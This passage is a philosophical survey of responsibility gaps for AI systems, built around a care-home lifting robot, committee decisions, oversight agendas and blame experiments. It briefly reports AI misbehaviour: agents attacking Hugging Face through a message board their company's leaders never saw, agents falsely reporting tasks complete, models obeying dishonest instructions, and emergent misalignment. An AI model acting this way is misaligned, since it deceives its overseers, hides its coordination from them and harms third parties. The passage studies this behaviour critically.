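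Sparrow's case, unlike Matthias's, rests on more than unpredictability. An army might find a child assassin more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child still decides whether to kill. Sparrow places future weapons alongside child soldiers, as agents too independent for their commanders to control but not developed enough to be responsible themselves.

The comparison can also support blaming the commander. Few people would excuse a commander who gave rifles to ten-year-olds on the ground that he could not control whom they shot. He created that lack of control, which is a reason to blame him. A narrower gap remains, because somebody may have been reckless in sending the weapon, but nobody decided to kill those prisoners as a human pilot would have done. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle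 who is responsible.

### Models that stop learning at release

Matthias's elevators and Sparrow's weapons learn from experience during use. Most current language models have fixed parameters after release, so Matthias's premise, as he wrote it, does not apply to them. But the models' generality, opacity and autonomy have some of the same effects as learning during use.

A developer cannot write a full manual for a general-purpose system because it can receive too many different messages. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what anyone could test. The developer also cannot work out the untested replies from the parameters, because the system is opaque. Matthias had already made this point about neural networks that have finished training.

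*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that several features of language models, including their tendencies to make things up and flatter users, create a responsibility gap when chatbots give personal advice. Neither tendency depends on the model learning while in use. But developers now know about both, so a company that sells a chatbot as a counsellor can hardly use them as an excuse.

Autonomy weakens control more directly, because an agent may act before anyone can intervene. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of an AI agent, so it might commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But complete control is too high a standard, and Matthias requires only enough control. We blame a driver who takes a van onto an icy road with bald tyres, even though nobody has complete control of a van on ice.

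*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) discusses a "proxy gap", which arises when an AI agent represents a person but acts partly on its own. Suppose a customer lets an assistant arrange deliveries for her, and it accepts a contract she would never have signed. She did not know about the contract, but she or the company behind the assistant had decided that it could sign without asking, so the fault may lie with whoever made that decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no responsible person or company behind them. Looking for an owner could then be futile, whether or not the agent had learned anything in use.

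Unlike the elevator manufacturer in Matthias's example, the developer of a fixed model can test the version that people will use. But the developer still cannot foresee most of the model's individual replies, and whether that excuses it depends on how much a maker needs to know to be blamed.

### Knowing the kind of failure but not the instance

Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict learning machines statistically. A manufacturer might show, for example, that 97% of its elevators operate within 1% of their best possible performance. He answers that this does not rule out errors, and so does not help decide who is responsible for one. He is right that the figure alone does not settle who is responsible, because a manufacturer could reach it after doing everything it reasonably could or while ignoring a cheap remedy.

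But a maker that knows its system's error rate knows what risk it is imposing on other people. Suppose a second camera would cut the number of obstacles that a fleet of vans misses from about 100 a year to 50. If the maker of the braking system leaves the camera out to save a little money, it is to blame for imposing the larger risk, even though it could not have foreseen where or when a van would hit a cyclist.

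Matthias and Sparrow both concede that knowledge of a kind of failure can affect who is responsible, even when nobody foresaw the particular instance. Matthias says in a footnote that the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for the sale if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He excuses the programmer for a false alarm because it was the less dangerous error and people knew the machine's limits beforehand. Sparrow similarly allows responsibility to pass from the maker to a buyer who was warned.

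Some harms will remain after a maker has taken every reasonable precaution. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller compare these harms to the collapse of a bridge that engineers built with proper care. Nobody is to blame, and they think society can accept this if makers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and make failures as rare as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume a disputed point, that standards of reasonable care can be set for AI as engineers have set them for bridges.

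To be blamed, a maker also needs to know enough about a kind of failure to act on it. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code would have known only that learning systems sometimes surprise people, which was not enough to work out what to test. It would have had a good excuse. This is perhaps the closest real case to the gap Matthias described.

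### Four gaps

Matthias was concerned mainly with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also create gaps in other forms of responsibility:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is fairly to blame for a wrong | An automated car has an avoidable crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its conclusion |
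| Public accountability | An explanation from public agencies that a public forum can question and judge | A state government's contractor cannot or will not explain why its welfare software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Soldiers know the law on using a new weapon, but lack the training to follow it or the strength to resist pressure from superiors |

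The welfare example comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), about benefit systems in some US states. In older welfare offices, the officials who met claimants had considerable discretion. Software moves much of that discretion to the programmers who translate the law into code and the analysts who supply the data. They often work for private companies that do not answer to voters. If several agencies have exchanged a claimant's data, she may be unable to find out who made a mistake in her case.

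All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. A contractor could refuse to explain a program made of twenty written rules. The gaps also need different remedies. A tool that explained a diagnosis might help the doctor answer her patient, but it would not train the soldiers or make a contractor disclose its code. A manager who sincerely believes that preventing harm is somebody else's job might never look at the system, even if it were perfectly transparent.

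### Many hands

Organisations produced culpability gaps before AI did. Many people contribute to a harm, but none of them individually did or knew enough to deserve the blame for it. This is usually called the problem of many hands, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998. An automated car increases the number of contributors. For one crash, they may include a driver, a car maker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose journeys supplied data, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

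Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, different people at the company knew different parts of what was going wrong. One team had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders who later decided how to respond to the outage had not heard of the board. Each of these people has at least a partial excuse, but the company has less of one, because its staff together had the information and it was responsible for how they shared it.

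A committee can create a gap in responsibility even when all its members are well informed. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a braking system. Company policy is to release it if both the tests and the monitoring plans are good enough, and the managers vote on each condition separately.

| | Are the tests good enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Would this manager release it? |
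|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, under the policy |

The committee releases the system although two of its three members would not have done so. If the monitoring fails and a van hits somebody, Manager B can say she voted against the monitoring, and Manager C can say he thought the system unfit for release. Manager A supported the release but could not have carried either vote alone.

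Theorists call this a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports Braham and van Hees's 2018 result that such a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and the fragmentation of responsibility between people only if one person dictates the group's decision. A company can avoid the problem by giving one manager the final say, but it then loses the protection of requiring several people to agree.

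*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a group of interacting AI agents can also create a problem of many hands. If the agents cannot fairly be blamed, each extra agent adds a cause of the harm without adding anyone to blame.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents make accountability impossible. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the members of a group, and require the division to meet four conditions:

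- **Causation:** only members who affected the outcome receive a share.
- **Foresight:** no member's share is larger than the probability that this member could have given to the outcome when acting.
- **Substance:** at least one member's share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic program advises a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores for each agent and call the smallest product in the loop Λ.

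They then argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). A complete division therefore requires

*n*(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each agent can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot close this gap unless they also make the agents less independent.

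The result depends heavily on the foresight condition, which has strange implications even when no machine is involved. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and shoots at a stranger, who dies. He could have foreseen the death with a probability of only one in six, so under this condition his share of responsibility cannot exceed a sixth. Nobody else contributed, so the other five-sixths belongs to nobody, even though the man is clearly to blame for the death. The completeness condition is doubtful too, because two people who burn down a house together can each deserve full blame.

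The limit of 1 − Λ on foresight is also questionable. If a group of trading agents nearly always causes a market crash, the people working with them can expect one, no matter how independently each agent behaves. As with the braking system, they may know the kind of outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it.

None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three invented examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both with a threshold of 0.67, while a government office has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only when they assume that its agents become more autonomous. They also generated 3,000 random groups and found that responsibility was left over only in groups above the threshold. The formulas for the leftover amount and the threshold agree by simple algebra, so no other result was possible. They acknowledge that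 these experiments check that the model is consistent and do not show that it describes real organisations.

Real organisations contain loops, and a person talking to a chatbot arguably forms a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. But the proof also assumes that each loop settles into a single stable pattern, and Tibebu and Shemtaga leave estimating the autonomy scores in working systems to future work. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

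Real organisations are least likely to meet the assumption that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome. The hospital example includes five doctors and three programs, but leaves out the developer who built the programs and the managers who bought them and can switch them off. In a real hospital, those people would have helped decide how much the programs could do without a doctor's approval.

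## Can people be responsible for harm they did not foresee?

Someone usually decides in advance how much a machine may do without human approval, and several philosophers trace responsibility for unforeseen harm to that decision. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a case that is useful for comparing their views. David, who manages one of the best care homes in the country, introduces robots that help elderly residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which adjust their pressure and speed to each resident's preferences. One day Tom, a resident, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running in the garden. For reasons no one can discern, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching Tom's shoulders and wrists and leaving him in severe pain.

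Porter classes this as emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among a system's parts and its surroundings, so engineers cannot fully control it by controlling each part. Nobody foresaw the movement or the injury, and she accepts that nobody was careless. Matthias would conclude that neither David nor the developer had enough control to be responsible. But the developer's responsibility depends largely on whether they had tested the robot in noisy rooms, which Porter does not say. Care homes have televisions, alarms and vacuum cleaners as well as lawnmowers, so an engineer could expect noise without foreseeing this accident.

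### An accident or somebody's fault

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that Tom's injury cannot leave a responsibility gap, because the idea of a gap contradicts itself. By their definition, a gap exists if a machine or an organisation has done something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They reason as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody.
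2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame somebody.

This rules out a gap as they define it, but not under a weaker definition that requires only that blame seem fitting, since blame can seem fitting when nobody deserves it. It also doesn't rule out a gap under Johannes Himmelreich's 2019 definition, which says there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine does, but a person who did the same thing would have been. A carer who wrenched Tom's arms would bear heavy responsibility, so if the robot does it and nobody is responsible, there is a gap.

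Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call comparing a robot to an adult carer "the anthropomorphic mistake". A robot that cannot recognise moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler hurts someone by accident. But no care home would let a toddler lift its residents, so the comparison is also a reason to consider the role of whoever gave the robot that job.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers imagine responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. The harm may have been an accident for which blame is not appropriate. Or somebody may be indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who cannot control his car when it crashes but could have decided, while still sober, not to drive. The person to blame need not be the one who did the harm, since somebody who sabotages a car can be to blame for another driver's crash. If safety officers in a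 factory fail to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, the colleagues operating it have an excuse, but the safety officers may not.

This reply also answers part of a political worry. In a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, Karen Yeung warned that large technology companies could enjoy the benefits of AI without the burdens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so. This covers deliberate schemes, but a company can also benefit from confusion it never planned. An outsider would then have to show that the company should have prevented the confusion.

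If the developer of Tom's robot skipped an ordinary test with background noise, its engineers are indirectly to blame for the injury. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the injury was an accident and nobody deserves blame. Tom may still want to know what happened, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks address only gaps in blame, not the gaps in explanation that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described.

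### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap". A machine that is not a moral agent should at least behave as if it responded to moral reasons, to a degree that suits its job. It has a control gap if its actual control falls short of that standard.

One account of how much control is enough compares two drivers. A drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk whether or not he hits anyone. A sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes exposed them only to an acceptable risk. On this account, a machine has a control gap if it imposes more risk than is acceptable for that type of machine, even if it runs for years without hurting anybody.

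The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some flaws that people cannot help. Suppose a care home carries out 73,000 lifts a year. Human carers who injure a resident once in 20,000 lifts would cause about 3.7 injuries a year, and robots that do so once in 50,000 lifts would cause about 1.5. Suppose also that a cheap limit on pulling force would reduce the robots' rate to once in 500,000 lifts, or about one injury every seven years. Without the limit, the robots are safer than the carers but probably still have a control gap, because the developer could easily make them much safer.

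Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give no general method for deciding which risks are acceptable. They say a blameless accident must fall within the acceptable range, but that does not help with Tom, because the dispute is about whether anyone is to blame for his injury. An investigator would have to settle that by looking at things such as the cost of the force limit and what other developers do.

The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this. Two improve the machine's control, and two reduce the risk so that the machine needs less control.

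| Method | How it works | What it could mean for the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The machine becomes able to recognise moral reasons and act on them | Not an option for a lifting robot today |
| Meaningful human control | An operator understands the machine and can influence what it does | A trained carer stands beside Tom and can stop the lift |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent harmful events or limit their effects | The motors cannot exceed a fixed force, and the grip opens if Tom resists |
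| Social control | Rules restrict where and how people use the machine | A regulator allows the robot only in the conditions its developer has tested |

A force limit would have protected Tom even though nobody had thought of lawnmowers. Engineers can stop the robot from pulling too hard without knowing what would make it do so. However, a heavier resident may need more force than the limit allows.

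In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective. He keeps part of it but divides it in two. An "epistemic responsibility gap" exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame. Suppose the developer had recently changed how the robot filters sound, David's staff had set it up beside an open window, and nobody had recorded either change. One of them may be at fault, but nobody can tell which. A "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed. It might arise if the carer in the room saw the robot pulling too hard but had no stop button, while an engineer in another city could stop the robot but not see Tom. Better records would help with the first problem, and a stop button in the room would help with the second.

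### The decision to delegate

Porter agrees that David and the engineers lacked control and knowledge at the moment the robot pulled. She argues that they must still answer for the injury because they had delegated the lifting to a machine. A learning system takes over decisions that a person would otherwise make while doing the task. A washing machine follows steps fixed by its designers, so using one is not delegation in this sense. People who hand over decisions to a learning system give up direct control of them, so they cannot use that loss of control as an excuse.

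Starting an activity does not by itself make a person responsible for everything that results. In Porter's example, someone who organises a cricket match does not have to answer for the injury if the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. David, however, put the robot in a carer's place and authorised it to act there, so Porter concludes that its harmful effects are attributable to him as if he had acted personally.

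They are attributable to other people as well. The engineers decide that they have set suitable limits on the robot, regulators approve it for use, and David puts it to work. In each group, Porter holds the final decision-makers responsible. That excludes a computer scientist whose discovery the engineers used, and tends to spare the carer who starts the robot under David's policy. Porter thinks a future machine might share the responsibility, but no present one does.

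In Porter's sense, attributing the injury to David makes him answerable to Tom for his decision, but not yet to blame. This claim is easier to accept than the drunk-driving comparison behind it. The driver did something wrong earlier, when he could foresee what kind of harm might follow. Manuel Vargas showed in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often lack such foresight. In one of his examples, a teenager makes himself callous to be popular, and as a manager many years later he dismisses his staff cruelly. The teenager could hardly have foreseen those dismissals. David is closer to the driver, since anyone who buys a lifting machine knows it might hurt somebody. However, Porter's principle covers all harm the robot causes, including kinds nobody could have imagined. That is reasonable if David only has to explain himself, but blaming him needs a further argument.

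### A stricter test for blame

Porter supplies one. She holds that the people who delegate to a machine escape blame only if they meet all these conditions:

- They were not negligent.
- They considered the moral side of the risk as well as its size, including who bears it, who benefits and whether those exposed can refuse.
- The machine serves a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

A careful decision with a morally neutral purpose fails this test. Porter applies it to Jacinta, whose self-driving car injures a child in a street striped with tree shadows. If Jacinta took the car out for vanity, she is partly to blame, even though she broke no rule and could not have foreseen the accident. If she chose it because it was safer or less polluting, she may not be. In the care home case, David would probably pass the test if he had considered the risks fairly and wanted to protect residents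 and staff from injuries, but he would fail if he had taken the same care and wanted only to cut wages.

One objection is that the test demands too much, because almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, and much of it serves only their convenience. Porter replies that delegating to a machine creates a particularly serious risk. The machine may behave in surprising ways, people have less control over it, and it can cause accidents that a person would not. A single fault can also affect many people, because all machines of the same type may share it. She adds that a person with a small part in the decision bears only a small part of the blame. She also warns that a weaker test would make "agency laundering" easier, where people put a machine between themselves and a harm to avoid answering for it.

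These replies do not fully meet the objection. Suppose the self-driving car injures half as many people per mile as Jacinta would if she drove, and she uses it just because she likes being driven. She exposes pedestrians to less risk than if she drove the same trip herself, yet under Porter's test she may be to blame for an accident that most people would excuse in a careful driver. The car's unusual features are good reasons for engineers to test it thoroughly, but weaker reasons to blame a passenger who has made the street safer.

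The test is more convincing when one group takes the profit and another bears the danger. If a home's owner keeps the savings from a robot while frail residents who cannot refuse it run the risk, the residents have a complaint even if the robot's engineers were careful. Porter quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it matters morally whether a person risks his own life or somebody else's to make a fortune. But the residents' complaint is about the terms on which the home used the robot, so it would be just as strong if Tom had never been hurt.

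People who want to avoid blame also have an incentive to claim a good purpose. Porter acknowledges this, but replies that persuading others of a good purpose is different from having one. In practice, an investigator could ask David what he wrote down before he bought the robots, and whether he compared them with hiring more carers or buying a simple hoist.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

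Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system simply by declaring that they are, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. For example, someone might say, "This happened in my home, and I will answer for it." Kiener thinks people can make such a declaration before or after the harm. He rejects a harsher proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, under which a military commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

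In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. He draws on vicarious responsibility, in which one person answers for what another has done. For example, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour an apology and a new pane, even if the parent did nothing wrong. On Goetze's view, the robot's engineers must take responsibility, whereas on Kiener's view, David or an engineer can choose to.

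Taking responsibility fills a gap in answerability if the person who takes it can give a proper answer. David can explain why he bought the robot and what he will change, but the developer probably has the records that show why it pulled. Some declarations of responsibility explain very little, such as Peter Lee's apology for Tay.

If David was not to blame before he spoke, speaking does not make him blameworthy. It therefore does not fill a gap in blame, and punishing him would be unjust. Someone who wants a culprit will say that Kiener and Goetze have only renamed the problem, but Tom may not want a culprit. If he wants to know why he was hurt and whether it will happen again, an engineer with access to the records can tell him most of that without being at fault.

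If responsibility depends on a voluntary declaration, Tom has no one to hold responsible when everybody stays silent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address this problem with what they call strict moral answerability. People whose role requires them to guard against a type of harm must answer for it when it occurs, even if they neither volunteered nor were at fault. The people whose interests the role protects have standing to demand an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct what the machine did.

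Baum and colleagues defend this against an objection by the philosopher Shoemaker, who holds that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and that an unforeseeable harm offers none. They reply that an opportunity to guard against a type of harm is enough, even if the person had no opportunity to prevent the particular instance. David could not have prevented this particular pull, but he is answerable for it because he had many earlier chances to take precautions against lifting injuries.

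The reply depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. David could guard against "injury by a lifting robot", but probably not against "injury caused by odd instructions and a lawnmower". The broader description seems right here, because a force limit protects residents from both. But some harms are new even in kind, as emergent misalignment was when researchers discovered it. One could still say that a company training a chatbot had a duty to guard against "harm by chatbots", but the company could not tell from such a broad duty what to do.

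### Keeping a machine responsive to human reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treated the problem as one of design in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which set two conditions for a machine to be under meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would change if those reasons changed. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

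Neither condition requires a person to approve each movement, so a lifting robot could meet both while David was out of the building. But tracking failed when the robot injured Tom, because its movements depended on the noise of a lawnmower, which had nothing to do with how anyone wanted Tom lifted. Whether tracing also failed depends on what the people involved knew. If an engineer knew that noise could distort the robot's reading of a resident's wishes, there is someone to ask why it was running beside an open window. If nobody knew, tracing failed too, because nobody understood the robot well enough.

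It is less clear whether one failed lift shows that the robot as a whole fails to track human reasons. A robot that responds correctly in 99,999 lifts out of 100,000 tracks them very well, and the two conditions do not specify how reliable it must be. That again raises the question of how much risk is acceptable.

A designer also has to decide which reasons the robot should track, and whose. David may want the morning lifts finished by nine, while Tom wants to get up slowly. Veluwenkamp argues, in another paper that Baum and colleagues discuss, that a machine must track the reasons that really count, which may differ from the ones that move its operator. A robot that hurried residents out of their chairs to please a manager would be under somebody's control, but that kind of control would not protect Tom.

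Reasons can also be close to an action or far from it. Baum and colleagues take an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which a self-driving car brakes, merges and gives way correctly, but the journey as a whole is wrong because the car does not follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

### Oversight before an agent acts

This difficulty grows with AI agents that carry out long tasks. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that answers dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, because the slot is taken or the request came late. Students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week it has declined far too many of their requests. The agent would save the head of the group little work if she had to approve every reply, but if she reviewed its work only at intervals, she would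 discover the pattern after the students had lost their supervision.

Baum and colleagues recommend that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she reviews patterns in the agent's actions and revises the agenda. She might discover that she never told the agent how much supervision mattered because it seemed too obvious to mention.

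An agenda for the lifting robot could look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Instruction for the robot |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help residents stand up when they want to |
| Limits | Never exceed the force that a physical therapist has set for this resident |
| Values | Put comfort before speed |
| Handing over | Stop and call a carer if the resident's wishes are unclear |

The last instruction might have saved Tom even if no one had thought of the lawnmower, but only if the robot had detected that his wishes were unclear. The force limit does not depend on the robot detecting this.

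If harm occurs, Baum and colleagues use the agenda to work out who must answer for it. David must answer, and may be to blame, if he wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results. The developer must answer if the agenda was reasonable but the robot did not follow it. If neither of them did anything wrong, David still owes Tom an explanation but need not admit guilt. More than one person may have to answer in full for the same injury, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. This avoids the assumption behind Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof, which treated responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide.

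Baum and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal: an organisation can write agendas and keep inspection records without changing what its system does, and the paperwork may create an illusion of control. They think their standards make such pretence easier to identify, but concede that the standards cannot prevent it. Records can also mislead an honest inspector. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported a task complete when the computer's state showed that it was not. An inspector therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's account. Baum and colleagues say that if an agent used for high-risk work cannot meet their requirements, people should postpone using it.

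Their account is a philosophical argument, and they have not tested whether busy people would keep an agenda up to date. It also covers only deployments in which one person oversees one or more agents, not groups of agents that negotiate with one another or cases where an institution is the overseer. The attack on Hugging Face falls outside the account for both reasons.

### Could a gap be welcome?

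John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, whereas all these other philosophers treat it as something to deny, close or work around. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something important undone. He says people can cope by deceiving themselves that the choice was not tragic, by making it and living with the consequences, or by handing it to somebody else. Each approach has drawbacks, and handing the choice over usually moves the burden to another person. A machine, however, can make the choice without suffering for it. Danaher thinks people gain this advantage only if they accept that nobody is responsible for some of the resulting harms.

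Suppose two residents of a care home fall at the same moment and only one carer is on duty. Whichever resident she helps first, the other has to wait on the floor in pain, and the carer may feel guilty for years. If a machine had ranked the two calls and sent her to one of them, she would have less reason to blame herself.

The machine does relieve the carer, but part of the choice has only moved to other people. Somebody decided what the machine should prioritise, or trained it on carers' earlier decisions, and somebody decided that one carer was enough at night. Guilt can also be useful, because a carer who feels terrible about leaving a resident on the floor is likely to demand a second carer. A manager who sees only the machine's ranking may not notice that anything was wrong. Danaher's argument is strongest where the conflict is unavoidable and the people who set up the machine have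 dealt with it openly. Even then, the home can spare the carer blame and still give the injured resident an explanation.

Tom's case has no such benefit. The robot did not spare David or his staff a tragic choice, because lifting Tom gently would not have harmed anybody else. It did spare them heavy work, which is a good reason to use it, but that does not make it good that nobody answers for the injury.

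### The verdicts on the robot

The views differ mainly when everyone has taken reasonable care. In Porter's case, the purpose of the robot then matters as well.

| | The developer skipped a routine noise test | Everyone took care, and David wanted to prevent injuries | Everyone took care, but David wanted only to cut wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | The developer's engineers are indirectly to blame | It was an accident, and nobody is to blame | It was an accident, if the risk was acceptable |
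| Porter | Those who passed the robot as ready are to blame, and David and the regulators must justify their own decisions | All of them must justify their decisions, but nobody is to blame | All of them must justify their decisions, and David is to blame |
| Kiener (2022) and Goetze | The engineers are to blame in the ordinary way | Nobody is to blame, but David or the engineers can take responsibility (Kiener), or the engineers must (Goetze) | The same |
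| Baum and colleagues | The developer must answer and may be to blame | David must answer without being to blame | David must answer, and his reasons may not satisfy Tom |

The conditions for meaningful human control are used here to judge the robot rather than a person. The robot failed to track the right reasons in that lift, and the home should not have been using it unless someone understood it well enough to take responsibility for it.

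All of these views lead to much the same practical advice for David and the developer. They should test the robot in the conditions of a real care home, limit what it can do when it goes wrong, and give the carer a way to stop it. They should also keep records that would explain an injury, and decide beforehand who will give the explanation. They can do all of this without having thought of a lawnmower, and even Danaher's defence of gaps gives them no reason to skip any of it.

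The disagreement matters most to Tom if everyone was careful. Under Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, he has had bad luck, and their argument about blame gives him no claim to an explanation. Porter gives him that claim, as do Baum and colleagues. This seems right, because Tom was living in David's care and did not design, approve or choose the robot. Porter also claims that David's motives can make him blameworthy for an injury he took every reasonable care to prevent, which is much harder to accept. None of these views settles who should pay for Tom's treatment, because the law can require a company to pay even if nobody was at fault.

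## Who gets the blame in practice?

A resident's family, a jury or a government minister will usually decide whom to blame without consulting any of these theories. But their judgements help determine who loses a job, faces a trial or has to change a product.

### Blame in experiments

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked 394 US residents about bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant is released before trial. The cases came from Broward County, Florida, where courts use a program called COMPAS to score each defendant's risk. Each participant read eight cases, four involving an AI program and four a human judge. For 200 participants, the program or human advised another judge, who followed the advice, while for the other 194, the program or human made the decision. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they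 agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

Participants did not blame the program significantly more or less than the human. They rated humans at least 0.2 of a point higher on responsibility for the task itself, including the authority and skill to do it. They agreed most strongly that whoever advised or decided, program or person, should justify the result.

Participants in this study blamed humans and programs equally, but blamed both only a little. Of the eight kinds of responsibility, they were least willing to assign blame and liability, whether to humans or programs. Lima and colleagues did not ask about the program's developers, so their results cannot show whether blaming a machine protects its makers. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

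Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied why people blame machines. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The system's sophistication varied between groups. Participants blamed the system more when they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more willing to think so when it was more sophisticated. Greater sophistication also shifted some blame from the user to the system.

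In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risked causing harm. Participants blamed all three to a similar degree, but they blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

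Whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame on its maker depends partly on how researchers measure blame. Minjoo Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people blamed an AI system more after imagining it with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who saw more of a human mind in the system gave the company less blame when they divided blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. If a participant has 100 points to divide and raises the machine's share from 10 to 30, the other parties must lose 20 points, even if he thinks they are just as guilty as before. Separate ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people have excused the company.

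In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content*, Earp and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing beneficial or harmful material with an ordinary language model, a model fine-tuned on their own earlier work, or no AI. Participants generally gave users of the fine-tuned model more credit for good results than users of the ordinary model, but did not blame them significantly more or less for bad ones. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than people who had used no AI.

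Users may nevertheless feel less responsible for what they delegate. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom could earn extra money by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making more profit, without telling it to lie. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did. The studies measured cheating, not blame, but they suggest that vague instructions make it easier for people to do wrong without feeling that they have.

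Surveys can't settle who deserves blame. Even if most people blamed the toddler who released the van's handbrake, the toddler would still be unable to recognise moral reasons. Researchers also tell participants who knew what, whereas in a real case somebody has to find out. But experiments can show that people respond to something irrelevant. For example, a machine's imaginary hobby has no bearing on what its maker knew or controlled, so if it lowers the maker's share of blame, people are making a mistake.

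### Explanations that shift blame

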